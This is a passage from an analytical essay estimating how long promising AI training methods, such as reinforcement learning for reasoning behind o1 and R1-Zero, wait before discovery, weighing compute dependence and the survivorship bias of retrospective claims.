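| The same gain as growth in training compute | About 10 months | More than 3 years |
| Growth in compute while a method waits | 4 times | 256 times |

The two-year interval is a guess. If such a method becomes possible every year instead of every two, the number of undiscovered methods doubles in both columns. The calculation also assumes that separate gains multiply, which they may not.

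The last row matters because, after a long delay, laboratories have far more computing than the method first needed, so they can scale it up very quickly once they find it. Something like this happened after o1. The reasoning stage was a small enough share of total training compute that OpenAI could use ten times as much for that stage in o3, a few months later, without adding much to the overall cost of training. A short delay leaves less room to scale up this quickly.

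Reinforcement learning for reasoning fits both columns to some extent. If GPT-3 was the last thing the method needed, the delay was more than three years up to Brown's conviction in autumn 2023 and more than four up to o1's release. If it was GPT-4, OpenAI's delay was 14 or 15 months, which is short for research and includes the time needed to run experiments. GPT-3's weakness at mathematics makes the shorter figure much more believable, at least for a jump in reasoning. Anyone who argues from the longer figure is claiming an overhang about thirty times larger in compute terms, based on a model that probably couldn't have used the method.

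#### The link to compute

A stronger objection is that the gain itself depended on growth in compute. The factor of ten applies to GPT-4o. The same training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, and in chess, models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Because the method's value grew with the base model, today's gain overstates how much capability was available but unused in 2020.

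Compute also matters for finding methods. Patel relays Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's argument that past advances such as reasoning needed many orders of magnitude more compute. They expect progress to slow if chips, power and money can't keep growing at this rate after about 2030. If they are right, there is no large store of unused methods that clever people could find on fixed hardware. Brown's remark that experiments became easier as models got better and faster also supports their view.

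R1-Zero's figures count against the strongest version of this view. The final run took about 0.3% as many FLOP as the base model, and a trial at a tenth of that size would probably still have shown an effect. Only the base model needed the growth in compute, and companies were already paying for that for other reasons. So a method that depends heavily on compute can still be overlooked, but only once a good enough base model exists.

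#### One famous case

The other weakness is that this is a single example, and people talk about it because it worked. Nobody writes about the ideas that looked just as promising in 2022 but would have failed at scale. Douglas says that Noam Shazeer, one of the most successful designers of language models, estimates that about 5% of his ideas work. At that rate, a laboratory would have to try about twenty ideas to find one that works, and it would be unfair to call the other nineteen neglected gains.

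According to TeamDay's interview summary *John Schulman*, Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on PPO, thinks ChatGPT could have been built years earlier. That makes at least three claims of this type, counting Brown's about poker, and all have the same problem, which is that they come from people looking back on their own successes.

A fair estimate of the average delay would also include methods that people found promptly, which nobody calls overdue. For example, Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and by June its researchers had worked out how to extend the model's context window sixteenfold. Leaving out such cases makes the average delay look too long, but it also looks too short because we can't count the methods that nobody has found yet.
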